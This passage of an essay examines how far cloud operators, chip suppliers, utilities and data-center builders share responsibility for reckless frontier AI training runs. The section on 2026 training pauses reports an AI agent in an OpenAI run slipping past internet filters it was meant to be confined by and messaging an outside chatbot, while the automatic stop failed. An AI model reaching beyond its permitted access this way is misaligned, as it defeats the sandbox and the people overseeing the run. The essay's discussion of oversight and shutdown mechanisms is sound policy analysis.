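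False alarms matter because most jobs in a cloud aren't frontier training. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and a detection program is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it will catch 19 of the runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. An operator that reported every alarm to the authorities would mostly be reporting innocent customers. It can avoid many of these false alarms by checking only customers who rent enough chips for a frontier run. There are few such customers, and the operator can ask them what they are doing.

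A customer that wants to hide is harder to catch, particularly because each operator sees only its own customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that apparently separate cloud customers may all be working for one actor. This is a serious problem for governments looking for secret projects. It matters less for judging the operators that serve OpenAI or Anthropic, because these labs announce their cloud partners and often plan their clusters with them.

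### Large isn't the same as dangerous

A cloud operator can usually tell that it is hosting a frontier training run, but it can't tell from its records whether the run is dangerous. Two labs could use the same number of chips for the same number of weeks and produce models with very different abilities, because the result also depends on their data and methods. Even the labs have to test a model to find out what it can do.

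The records show even less about safeguards. A power meter can't show whether a lab is monitoring the model during training or has decided in advance what would make it stop the run. If only reckless runs are wrong, the operator can't tell from these records whether a run is wrong, only how large the wrong would be if it were.

Better technology might fill part of this gap. Some chips have a sealed area, called an enclave, where a customer can run software and prove facts about it without revealing the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that enclaves could help check a workload without exposing the model or sensitive data. A lab might one day use one to prove that it had run a particular safety test, though someone would still have to judge whether the test was good.

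In the meantime, the operator can ask whether the lab is able to stop a dangerous run. If it doesn't know this about its largest customer, it has probably never asked, even though it already has a contract with the lab and staff who talk to it every week.

### Clouds as regulators' assistants

Heim and colleagues want cloud operators to help regulate AI, much as banks help combat money laundering. They propose four roles. As securers, operators would protect models from theft. As record keepers, they would store data on how much computing power each customer used, which investigators could consult after an accident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether customers are using the chips as declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

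Cloud operators already do some of this. They keep detailed records and can suspend any account. Their security is probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a government. The proposal depends most on new work in verification, because an operator can't currently check which data a lab trained on, or whether it ran a safety test, without looking at the lab's code or data.

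The US government adopted a small part of the idea. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud operators verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Under the proposal, the department could also have restricted some foreign customers' access, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

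BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, presented this proposal as a way to keep "foreign malicious cyber actors" out of American clouds. It had little to do with reckless American labs. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure firms that the proposal covered, objected that the definition of a cloud service had no "coherent and rational scope" and that the proposal didn't adequately explain what a good identity check would involve.

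President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Two months later, a public database still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as not finalized. The US has since introduced other customer checks, but those in its November 2026 rule on remote access are meant to identify customers with ties to China and certain other countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

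In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates billing records as ready to use now, and software that recognizes training as ready wherever customers cooperate. But Ansari finds that the US, the EU and the UK have all relied on developers to report their own computing figures, with no independent technical way to check them. A cloud operator that wants to verify anything about a lab's safety will therefore mostly have to do it on its own initiative.

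### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft acted on its own initiative in 2025, in a case unrelated to training. The Guardian reported on August 6 that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. EFF, a digital rights group, identifies the unit as Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, and credits the investigation to The Guardian with +972 Magazine and Local Call.

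Microsoft (2025) replied on August 15 that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. It had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once, and reported in May that it had found no evidence that the military was breaking the terms.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees on September 25 that the company had disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. The investigators had read Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and messages, but had never opened the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel.

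Brad Smith also thanked The Guardian, because its sources outside Microsoft had information that Microsoft couldn't access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft could see how much its customer was storing but not what the recordings contained, much as a cloud operator can see how many chips a lab uses but not what the model can do. Microsoft's records helped confirm a suspicion that somebody else had raised, but they hadn't been enough to raise one, or at least nobody had looked at them in the right way.

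Similarly, if a lab employee told a newspaper that the lab had skipped its safety tests and started a huge run in March, the cloud operator could check its billing records to see whether a run of that size had begun then, but not whether the lab had skipped the tests. An operator that refuses to read customers' data therefore needs another source for that information, such as an outside auditor or a confidential way for lab employees to contact it.

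The case also shows how much a customer can do before its supplier acts. The announcement came fifty days after the article. According to GeekWire, The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved its data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's request for comment. The Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, said Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would keep the military from continuing the surveillance through its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. An Israeli security official told the agency that the decision hadn't damaged the military's operational capabilities, though an official in that position would probably have said so even if it had.

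### Who stopped training in 2026

Labs halted some of their own training several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some runs in August because of cybersecurity concerns, as Deutscher reported in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026). Anthropic said in a post at the end of that month that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

More is public about OpenAI's next pause. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run was looking for information about a blogger. It was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but it found a gap in OpenAI's filters, reached an outside chatbot and, after a successful test, sent it 18 questions. OpenAI's system raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human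 reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use of those models with tools. It gave up on the model from the original run but planned to resume the paused work after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

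No cloud operator seems to have publicly claimed a part in any of these pauses, though one could have been involved privately. The September incident shows why the lab would usually act first. The agent's few short messages would have looked much like ordinary background activity in a cloud's traffic records. OpenAI noticed them because it was monitoring what the agent did, and only OpenAI knew that the agent wasn't supposed to be able to send them.

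Once OpenAI knew, though, a cloud operator could have helped. A second party that can stop a run independently is useful when, as here, the automatic stop fails and people hesitate. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and widely used, but cutting off one particular model isn't currently possible without seeing the customer's code. The operator could fairly precisely shut down a cluster devoted to a single training run, but it couldn't have copied OpenAI's later pause, which covered only certain models and uses. OpenAI also rents from more than one operator, so no single operator could have imposed that pause everywhere.

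Whether an operator may do this depends on its contract, and the large contracts between labs and clouds are mostly secret. Standard terms give operators considerable power. Amazon's customer agreement, for example, lets it suspend an account immediately if the customer's use poses a security risk to somebody else. That might well cover an agent attacking other companies' computers. It is much less clear that the clause covers a run whose only fault is that the lab hasn't tested the model properly. A lab spending billions of dollars can also negotiate its own terms.

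Operators could write clearer terms. Heim and colleagues suggest adding safety requirements for AI development to the terms of service. A contract could require the lab to report serious incidents to the operator and let the operator suspend a run until the lab had fixed the problem. In September, OpenAI set the conditions for resuming training and was also going to decide whether it had met them. With a clause like that, the operator would also have had to agree before training resumed on its machines.

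### If the lab can go elsewhere

Unlike ASML or TSMC, a cloud operator can stop one run without cutting off anyone else, and it knows who the customer is and roughly how large the run is. So it has a strong duty to ask about safeguards before it hosts a frontier run, and to stop the run if it gets good evidence that the lab is being reckless.

Shutting down a run by mistake would be expensive. At an assumed rent of $3 per accelerator per hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle would waste $7.2 million a day. So except in an emergency, the operator should first ask the lab for an explanation, and it can reduce the lab's computing power before cutting it off completely.

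The more common objection is that the lab would just move to another operator. That is more plausible before a run starts, if another operator has free chips, than halfway through. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as much harder to relocate than other AI work, because the machines must stay closely synchronized. The military unit in the Microsoft case only had to move stored files. A lab can also copy a half-trained model to another cloud, but can't continue training until it has a suitable cluster there. An operator therefore has more power over a run it is already hosting than over one it is still negotiating, provided it secured the right to stop the run before signing the contract.

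A delay won't necessarily make anyone safer. The lab might use it to fix the problem, or it might cut corners later to make up for lost time, perhaps with an operator that asks fewer questions. So a careful operator may sometimes do more good by setting conditions for keeping the lab as a customer than by turning it away.

A company has a financial incentive to believe this about a customer worth billions, and it is true only if the company would actually stop a dangerous run. An operator that earns most of its revenue from one lab may be unable to afford to do so. The operator would be more believable if it put the right to stop a run in the contract, gave a named person the authority to use it, and had that person report to someone other than the head of sales.

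If the lab refuses any such conditions and the operator has good reason to think the run is reckless, the operator should decline to host it, even if a competitor probably will. Declining may prevent very little. But by hosting the run, the operator would be choosing to take part in it, and on Kutz's view a willing competitor is no excuse. Microsoft's decision may not have ended the surveillance either, but the company had a good reason not to store the recordings itself.

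## What happens to distance when one company makes the chips, runs the cloud and trains the model?

When a cloud operator hosts a reckless training run, the customer is normally a separate company, but Google often hosts its own runs. It designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, installs them in its own data centers and trains its Gemini models on them. There is no sale when a TPU goes from Google's hardware team to its AI lab, so as a chip supplier Google is zero sales away from the decision to train.

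### Who does what

Several of Google's competitors also handle more than one step of the chain themselves, which economists call vertical integration.

| Company | Accelerators | Data centers | Own models | Other labs it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Google Cloud | Gemini | Anthropic |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon Web Services | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Maia | Azure | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
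| Meta | MTIA | Mostly for its own use | Muse | Few or none |
| SpaceX | Mostly buys Nvidia's | Colossus 1 and 2 | Grok | Anthropic, Google |
| Nvidia | Its own GPUs | Mostly other companies' | Nemotron | Nearly all, often through clouds |

Even Google relies on other companies for its TPUs, which the American chip company Broadcom co-designs and TSMC manufactures, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*.

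Amazon has become more integrated in the last two years. In 2024, Aguirre rated it a frontier company in cloud services but not in chip design or AI models. It has since worked with Anthropic on Project Rainier, a cluster of about a million Trainium chips, so at least its chips now seem good enough for frontier work.

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026 by buying xAI, Elon Musk's lab. In its May prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), the company disclosed that it was training its Grok 5 model at one Memphis data center while renting capacity to Anthropic.

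Nvidia is expanding in the opposite direction, from chips towards models. It develops the Nemotron models, and in September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, for almost $13 billion. Hugging Face mainly distributes finished models, so the purchase brings Nvidia closer to the people who use models than to the labs' decisions to train them.

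A company's distance can also differ from one training run to another. Google is zero sales away from a Gemini training run, but one sale away from a run that Anthropic does in Google's cloud. Training its own Nemotron models doesn't bring Nvidia any closer to OpenAI's next model.

### An excuse that needs somebody else

An outside supplier can at least try Hart and Honoré's defense that someone else freely chose to train the model, but Google can't use it for Gemini because Google itself chose to train it.

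A company might reply that its employees are other people. English law once accepted a version of this in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco store advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. Tesco had a defense if it had taken proper care and the fault was "another person's", and the House of Lords held that the store's manager counted as another person because he was too junior for his mistakes to be the company's.

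That reasoning wouldn't help Google much, because a decision made by the people who run Google is Google's decision. A store manager can forget to check a shelf without head office knowing, but a frontier training run uses so much expensive hardware that a company's top managers almost certainly have to approve it.

The boundary between two companies matters to responsibility because it affects who has authority over the work, though it may still seem arbitrary for so much to depend on it. When SpaceX bought xAI, the servers in Memphis stayed where they were and the same engineers went on training Grok, but SpaceX's directors gained the authority to order xAI to stop a training run. Musk ran both companies and could have stopped a run before or after the merger, so it made little difference to his personal responsibility.

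Company boundaries matter, then, mostly because they usually mark the limits of somebody's authority. Where they don't, we should look at the authority instead.

### Is a company one agent?

Blaming Google assumes that a company can be an agent, something that acts for reasons and can answer for what it does. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it has beliefs and goals and is organized to act on them. In their view, the group can be responsible for a choice if the choice is morally significant and the group can understand its options, judge them, and control which one it takes.

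One might think that "Google believes this" is just a short way of saying that most of its managers believe it. List and Pettit show why it can't be. Suppose three managers at an integrated company agree to withhold chips from a training run if the model could be dangerous and its safeguards are too weak. They vote as follows:

| Manager | Could the model be dangerous? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Withhold the chips? |
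|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud | No | Yes | No |
| Lab | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for withholding the chips and then votes to supply them. To be consistent, the company cannot follow the majority on every question. It could, for example, vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows from them. Here that means withholding the chips, although two of the three managers disagree. The company then has a position of its own, which it can reasonably be asked to justify.

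A company can have a position of its own without knowing everything its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American court came close to saying that a company does know everything its employees know. A customer kept withdrawing more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to report this as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the bank's employees knew, and the appeals court approved, partly because companies divide knowledge among departments. Other courts have often been reluctant to go that far.

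Their reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a safety tester at Google knows that a model behaves deceptively, and a planner in another building knows that the lab will get 50,000 more chips on Monday. Nobody knows both facts. If Google should have had a way to connect them, its ignorance is culpable, like that of the doctor who didn't read his journals. But some barriers between departments exist for good reason. Google Cloud staff who learn about Anthropic's plans should keep them from the Gemini team, and Google shouldn't count as culpably ignorant when that leaves the Gemini team uninformed.

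### Is the chip team really closer?

Google trains Gemini, but a Google engineer who designs TPUs may know less about the next Gemini training run than Nvidia's engineers know about some of OpenAI's. Chip designers start work years before anyone trains a model on the chip, whereas Nvidia sends people to help labs tune their software. Neither Google's chip designers nor Nvidia's engineers can stop a run. So working for the same company as the lab doesn't by itself make someone more to blame than an outside supplier's employee.

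The Google engineer's one advantage is that her complaint can reach an executive with authority over both the chips and the lab. Nvidia's engineer would have to persuade Nvidia to persuade OpenAI. Google's engineer therefore has somewhat more reason to speak up, and Google's executives have much more responsibility than either engineer.

Integration also removes a possible check. When a lab trains on a rented cluster, the cloud operator has its own record of the run and could shut it down if the lab hesitated. Google trains Gemini in its own data centers, so the people who have the record and could stop the run work for the same chief executive as the lab. Aguirre suggests that integration could make reporting rules harder to enforce, because less of the relevant information is public, although integrated companies may be better at meeting strict security standards. An outside auditor with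 access to Google's records of chip use could provide part of the check that a separate cloud operator would, but Google's promise in the White House accord doesn't specify that kind of access.

### A supplier with its own model to sell

Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic while competing with it. Google Cloud (2026) announced in April that it would provide Anthropic with several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses the capacity. Both suppliers also receive non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion more, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026).

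Anthropic warned investors that the large cloud providers might favor their own AI products, including in access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Suppose Google shut down one of Anthropic's training runs because, it said, Anthropic had skipped a safety test. If the run really was reckless, stopping it could be right even if Google was secretly delighted to delay a competitor. But outsiders who couldn't inspect the run would have to decide how far to trust Google. What they should conclude depends on how often a supplier in Google's position stops runs for other reasons:

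Chance that a stopped run was reckless = reckless runs stopped ÷ all runs stopped

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training runs, 50 are reckless. A neutral cloud operator stops 40 of the reckless runs and, by mistake, 10 careful ones, so a run it stops has an 80 percent chance of being reckless. An operator with its own lab stops the same 50 runs, plus 90 careful ones that compete with its own models, so the chance falls to 40 in 140, or 29 percent. Outsiders can't tell whether an operator with a lab is stopping runs for safety or to hurt competitors, so they would also suspect one that was sincere.

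A rival won't necessarily be too strict, though. Like any supplier, Google has reason to keep a huge customer, and delaying Anthropic could also lower the value of Google's stake in it.

### Musk's right to reclaim the compute

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is an example of these mixed motives. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, 2026). After the announcement, he wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity."

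A responsible cloud operator should want roughly this right to cut off a dangerous customer. However, the condition wasn't in the press release, and Euronews (2026) found no confirmation that it was in the contract. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity. Musk owns much of a competing lab, so he would be judging a competitor.

SpaceX doesn't need a safety reason to end the deal. The two agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX telling the US securities regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that a short lease would let SpaceX recover the chips if Grok needed them. If SpaceX gave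 notice next spring and cited the good of humanity, outsiders could not easily tell whether it really wanted the chips for Grok.

Ninety days' notice is also too long for an emergency. A lab could start a three-month training run on the day it got the notice and finish before it lost the chips. Training also may not happen on Colossus 1. Tom's Hardware reports that its mixture of chips is better suited to running finished models than training new ones, and that Anthropic needed it for running them. Losing it could still slow Anthropic's research, because Anthropic might move customers onto chips it now uses for other work. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill went on serving customers and most went on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

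For now, SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic happy, because one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* cites a New York Times report that in August Musk temporarily renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX therefore seems more likely to overlook a reckless run than to falsely accuse Anthropic of one.

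Published criteria and an independent auditor would make safety decisions more believable, whether they came from Nvidia or from a supplier that competes with its customer. A competing supplier should also apply the criteria to its own models, so that Google couldn't stop an Anthropic training run for lacking a test that Gemini had also skipped. It can also promise not to use the recovered chips for its own training. If Google stopped Anthropic's run and left 100,000 TPUs idle or gave them to a hospital's research project, it would still benefit from Anthropic's delay, but not from the extra chips.

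### Splitting up

Even if being one company makes Google more responsible, Google shouldn't be able to reduce its responsibility by splitting in two. Suppose it turned its hardware division into an independent company with the same engineers, and signed a ten-year contract to buy all of that company's chips. The chip designer would now be selling to the lab, but Gemini would get the same chips at the same time and be just as dangerous. As with TSMC's packaging business, moving the same work into a separate company shouldn't reduce anyone's responsibility for it.

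A real split changes some duties. The new company's directors couldn't order Google to stop a run, so we couldn't blame them for failing to do so. But they would have the same duty as any other chip supplier to ask about safeguards and set conditions. Google would remain responsible for its past runs, for training Gemini, and for how it arranged the split. If the ten-year contract prevented the new company from asking questions, Google couldn't later excuse itself by saying its supplier hadn't asked.

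Companies can also be deeply involved in projects they don't own. Google has agreed to cover up to $44 billion in lease payments on other companies' data centers to sell TPUs, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). Like Nvidia with its credit guarantees, Google can use its leverage to ask about safety before it signs, even though it doesn't own the buildings.

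There may still be a good safety reason to separate clouds from labs. Aguirre mentions the rules that split up electricity and railway companies as a possible model for AI, especially if governments want third parties to report on training. A cloud company that didn't train models would have no lab of its own to help by stopping someone else's run, so outsiders would have more reason to believe it when it said the run was dangerous.

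## Can power companies, data-center builders and clouds claim to be neutral infrastructure?

A telephone company isn't normally to blame for crimes that people plan over its lines. It serves anyone who pays, doesn't listen to the calls, and in many places can't legally turn customers away. Power companies, data-center builders and clouds could offer a similar defense for their part in a reckless training run. But some of them are much freer than others to refuse a customer, and a company that could have refused can't excuse itself by saying it had no choice.

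### Why electricity became scarce

The largest AI data centers need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November the computing hardware at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis could draw 946, and the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of the data-center estimates is probably off by a factor of more than 1.4.

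Companies can build a working site of this size on empty land in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The electricity supply usually takes longer. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts a typical solar, wind or battery project at about five years and a transmission line at about ten, and the waiting list for gas turbines runs into the early 2030s.

The result is long queues for a grid connection. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests for 438 gigawatts in June 2026, according to *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026). By August the total was 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid's record demand is only 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

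Most of these projects will probably never be built, since a developer can request connections in several places and build in only one. In *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, Kern (2026) quotes the state's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." But the serious projects have to wait in the same queue as the rest.

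Electricity is therefore a chokepoint at particular sites. A developer that hasn't started building can look for another grid or generate its own power. When the utility AEP Ohio paused new data-center connections, Meta got approval for a 400-megawatt gas plant beside its Prometheus site, and later raised the planned capacity to 700 megawatts. A company that has already filled its buildings with chips can't change its power supply as easily.

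### One data center and its power company

At New Carlisle, Amazon builds and owns the data center, Anthropic uses it, and Indiana Michigan Power (I&M) supplies the electricity. Epoch's figure leaves out cooling and other overheads, and Epoch normally adds about 20 percent for these at Amazon's sites. With that addition, the total is roughly 1,240 megawatts today and 2,310 when the site is finished in 2028. I&M's peak demand in Indiana was about 2,800 megawatts in 2024, so this one customer could nearly double it.

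I&M's most direct link to Anthropic is through Amazon, which buys power from I&M and rents computing to the lab. I&M clearly enables any training at the site it powers. Unlike a chipmaker, it keeps contributing throughout a training run, because the site can't store enough electricity to finish the run without it. In principle, I&M could stop a run within seconds. But it knows even less about the lab's safeguards than a cloud operator does, and it may not be allowed to refuse Amazon's business.

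### The duty to serve

Indiana law gives each electricity supplier an exclusive territory and requires every utility to provide "reasonably adequate service and facilities." Most American states that grant utilities local monopolies impose a similar duty. Building two sets of power lines down every street would be wasteful, so the state keeps competitors out, and in return the utility must serve everyone in its territory at prices that regulators approve.

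People also need electricity to heat their homes and keep their food from spoiling. If a utility's managers could choose their customers, they could cut off a newspaper that had criticized them or a shop that competed with a friend's. Centuries before anyone sold electricity, English judges were making innkeepers and carriers accept paying travelers, partly because someone stranded on the road at night had little power to bargain.

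Some of these reasons apply to Amazon too. It can't buy grid power from a rival utility at New Carlisle, and I&M shouldn't be able to refuse it out of spite. But training Anthropic's next model six months late wouldn't leave anyone without heat. The case for guaranteed service is therefore weaker for a gigawatt data center than for a household, and regulators have begun to treat the two differently.

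### What a utility can still decide

In February 2025, Indiana's regulators approved terms that I&M had negotiated with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer groups for new customers that want 70 megawatts or more at one site. These customers must commit to at least 12 years, plus an initial period in which they can increase their use gradually, and must pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity they reserve. The terms protect other customers from paying for power plants that a data center orders and then doesn't need.

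Such terms, usually called large-load tariffs, are unrelated to AI safety. But they show that a utility with a duty to serve can still set conditions if the regulator approves them and they apply to every customer of the same kind.

Texas has gone further. Kern explains that under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, large applicants must prove that they control their site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, and accept being cut off during an electricity shortage. Although the law isn't aimed at dangerous models, it means that somebody outside the lab will have the authority and equipment to disconnect a large cluster at short notice. If a government needed to stop a run and the lab wouldn't, it could use the same switch, though a site with its own generators might be able to keep going.

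On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the Texas grid until regulators had audited the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what applicants had to disclose, including their financing, power and water use, plans to limit noise and traffic, and who owns and controls each project. The list didn't include who would use the computers or for what purpose.

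The audit shows how much more information companies provide when they need something in return. Regulators had earlier asked 377 data-center firms about their water and power use, and only 28, about 7 percent, replied (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). Once a grid connection depended on answering, ERCOT got replies from 93 percent of 465 projects (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The groups and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. A regulator could use the same method to ask which lab will use a site and whether an outside auditor has checked the lab's safeguards. I&M can't refuse Amazon on its own judgment, but it could suggest these questions to its regulator.

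Data centers can avoid grid rules by generating all their own power. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the Texas pause exempted such data centers, so a lab that didn't want to answer the questions could burn gas on site. But a gas plant needs an air permit, and in September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing those to data centers too.

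The agency resumed its normal reviews in November, and the first permit seems to have gone to SpaceX. The grid audit isn't due until December 10. Abbott has since lost re-election, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules.

### The developer can choose

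In Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the campus and leases it to Oracle, which runs the computers there for OpenAI. Oracle told investors in September that it had received six of the eight buildings. Unlike a utility, Crusoe can't claim that it had to accept its customer. American law stops businesses from refusing customers because of their race or religion, but it lets them refuse a lab because of its poor safety record.

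The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* has a rule for landlords that fits infrastructure providers fairly well. A landlord normally isn't liable for what a tenant does, but can be liable for injuries to people outside the property if the landlord knew when signing the lease what the tenant planned to do there, and had reason to know that the tenant wouldn't take the special precautions needed to do it safely. For example, if someone rents a barn to a fireworks maker, knowing that the maker intends to ignore the fire code, and an explosion injures the neighbors, he can't defend himself by saying that he only supplied the barn.

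A developer can best set conditions before it signs a lease with a lab or its cloud operator. Once the lease is signed, the developer can insist only on what it contains for the next ten or fifteen years. Sites with an approved grid connection are hard to find, so a developer that has one could require an outside safety audit of any lab that uses the site for frontier training. Developers accept extra conditions themselves when they see a benefit. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that firms including Skybox and Mara signed up to the governor's standards within days of the pause.

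### The common carrier's defense

A common carrier offers to carry goods, people or messages for the public and must accept every customer on reasonable terms. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), a dispute over telephone service for a horse-racing news business, a California appeals court held that utilities and carriers are "not the censors of public or private morals." The court reasoned that a phone company has no more right to cut off a customer it suspects of helping bookmakers than a railroad has to refuse a passenger its staff think is on his way to commit a crime.

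The best case for this view rests on both fairness to the company and protection for its customers. It would be unjust to blame a carrier for serving someone whom the law forbids it to refuse. Blaming carriers for what their customers do would also give them a reason to read the mail, listen to calls and drop anyone who looked suspicious. Innocent people would lose essential services, with nobody to appeal to. So we may all be better off if the phone company doesn't monitor its customers and leaves crime to the police.

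Neutrality works well for phone companies because law enforcement judges their customers' conduct for them. Since 1961, US federal law has required a phone company to cut off a line when a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. No American agency currently has the job of deciding that a frontier training run is too reckless to continue, so if a power company, a data-center builder and a cloud each leave that judgment to the authorities, nobody makes it.

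This gives I&M a reason to support rules that would put someone competent in charge of evaluating AI models, and to build whatever disconnection equipment those rules require. It doesn't mean I&M's own engineers should evaluate the models. They would be bad at it, and the worry about arbitrary refusal would be just as strong.

The defense also covers only what the duty to serve compels. Regulated utilities usually earn a return on the money they invest in plants and lines, so large new customers can be very profitable, and many utilities advertise for them. Since voluntariness counts in Lepora and Goodin's formula, a utility that connects a data center because it must has a much stronger defense than one that spent two years persuading the developer to come.

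### Clouds already say no

Cloud companies would struggle to qualify as common carriers, though they like to present themselves as computing utilities. In a 1976 case about radio services, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a company isn't a common carrier if it makes "individualized decisions, in particular cases, whether and on what terms to deal." A multibillion-dollar contract between a cloud operator and an AI lab fits that description almost perfectly.

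Cloud operators also refuse service to some customers. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, because it thought Parler was failing to remove violent posts. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli military's subscriptions in 2025. An operator that has done this can't claim it lacks the power to refuse. It can only argue that using that power rarely is better for everyone.

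Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks that would knock them offline, has discussed the argument that infrastructure is neutral more publicly than almost any other internet company. In August 2019 it dropped 8chan, a message board where a gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso had apparently posted his manifesto. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he was uncomfortable deciding what may stay online. He also expected that 8chan would find another provider, and that dropping it would therefore take the pressure off Cloudflare without solving the underlying problem.

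In a policy statement three years later, Prince and his colleague Alissa Starzak argued that Cloudflare should have more freedom to refuse a site it hosts than one it only protects from attack. They compared protection to a fire department, which puts out fires in bad people's houses too. They also reported that dropping 8chan and an earlier site had led authoritarian governments to ask Cloudflare much more often to stop protecting human rights groups.

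Three days after publishing the statement, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment campaigns against individuals. Prince said the threats had become an emergency that put people's lives at risk, and that the police, whom Cloudflare had contacted, couldn't act fast enough. He still called the decision a dangerous precedent.

Prince's reasons support a default of neutrality with an exception for serious danger that the authorities aren't dealing with. A cloud operator that hosts a frontier training run has a weaker claim to that default than Cloudflare did, because it supplies the machines that run the training. Cloudflare itself also distinguished hosts as having more freedom to refuse service. The danger from a training run is less immediate than a death threat, but the authorities are even less prepared to handle it.

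The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss. If clouds routinely dropped labs, a government could press them to drop one for political reasons and cite safety as the reason. This is a good argument for refusing labs only over things an outsider can check, such as a missing test, and not over general unease about a company. But it does little to justify hosting a run when the operator has good evidence that it is reckless.

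### What American courts have protected

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies because they had given the group no special treatment and had done nothing closely connected to the attack. The court held that knowing some of their many users were terrorists and failing to remove them didn't count as helping with the attack.

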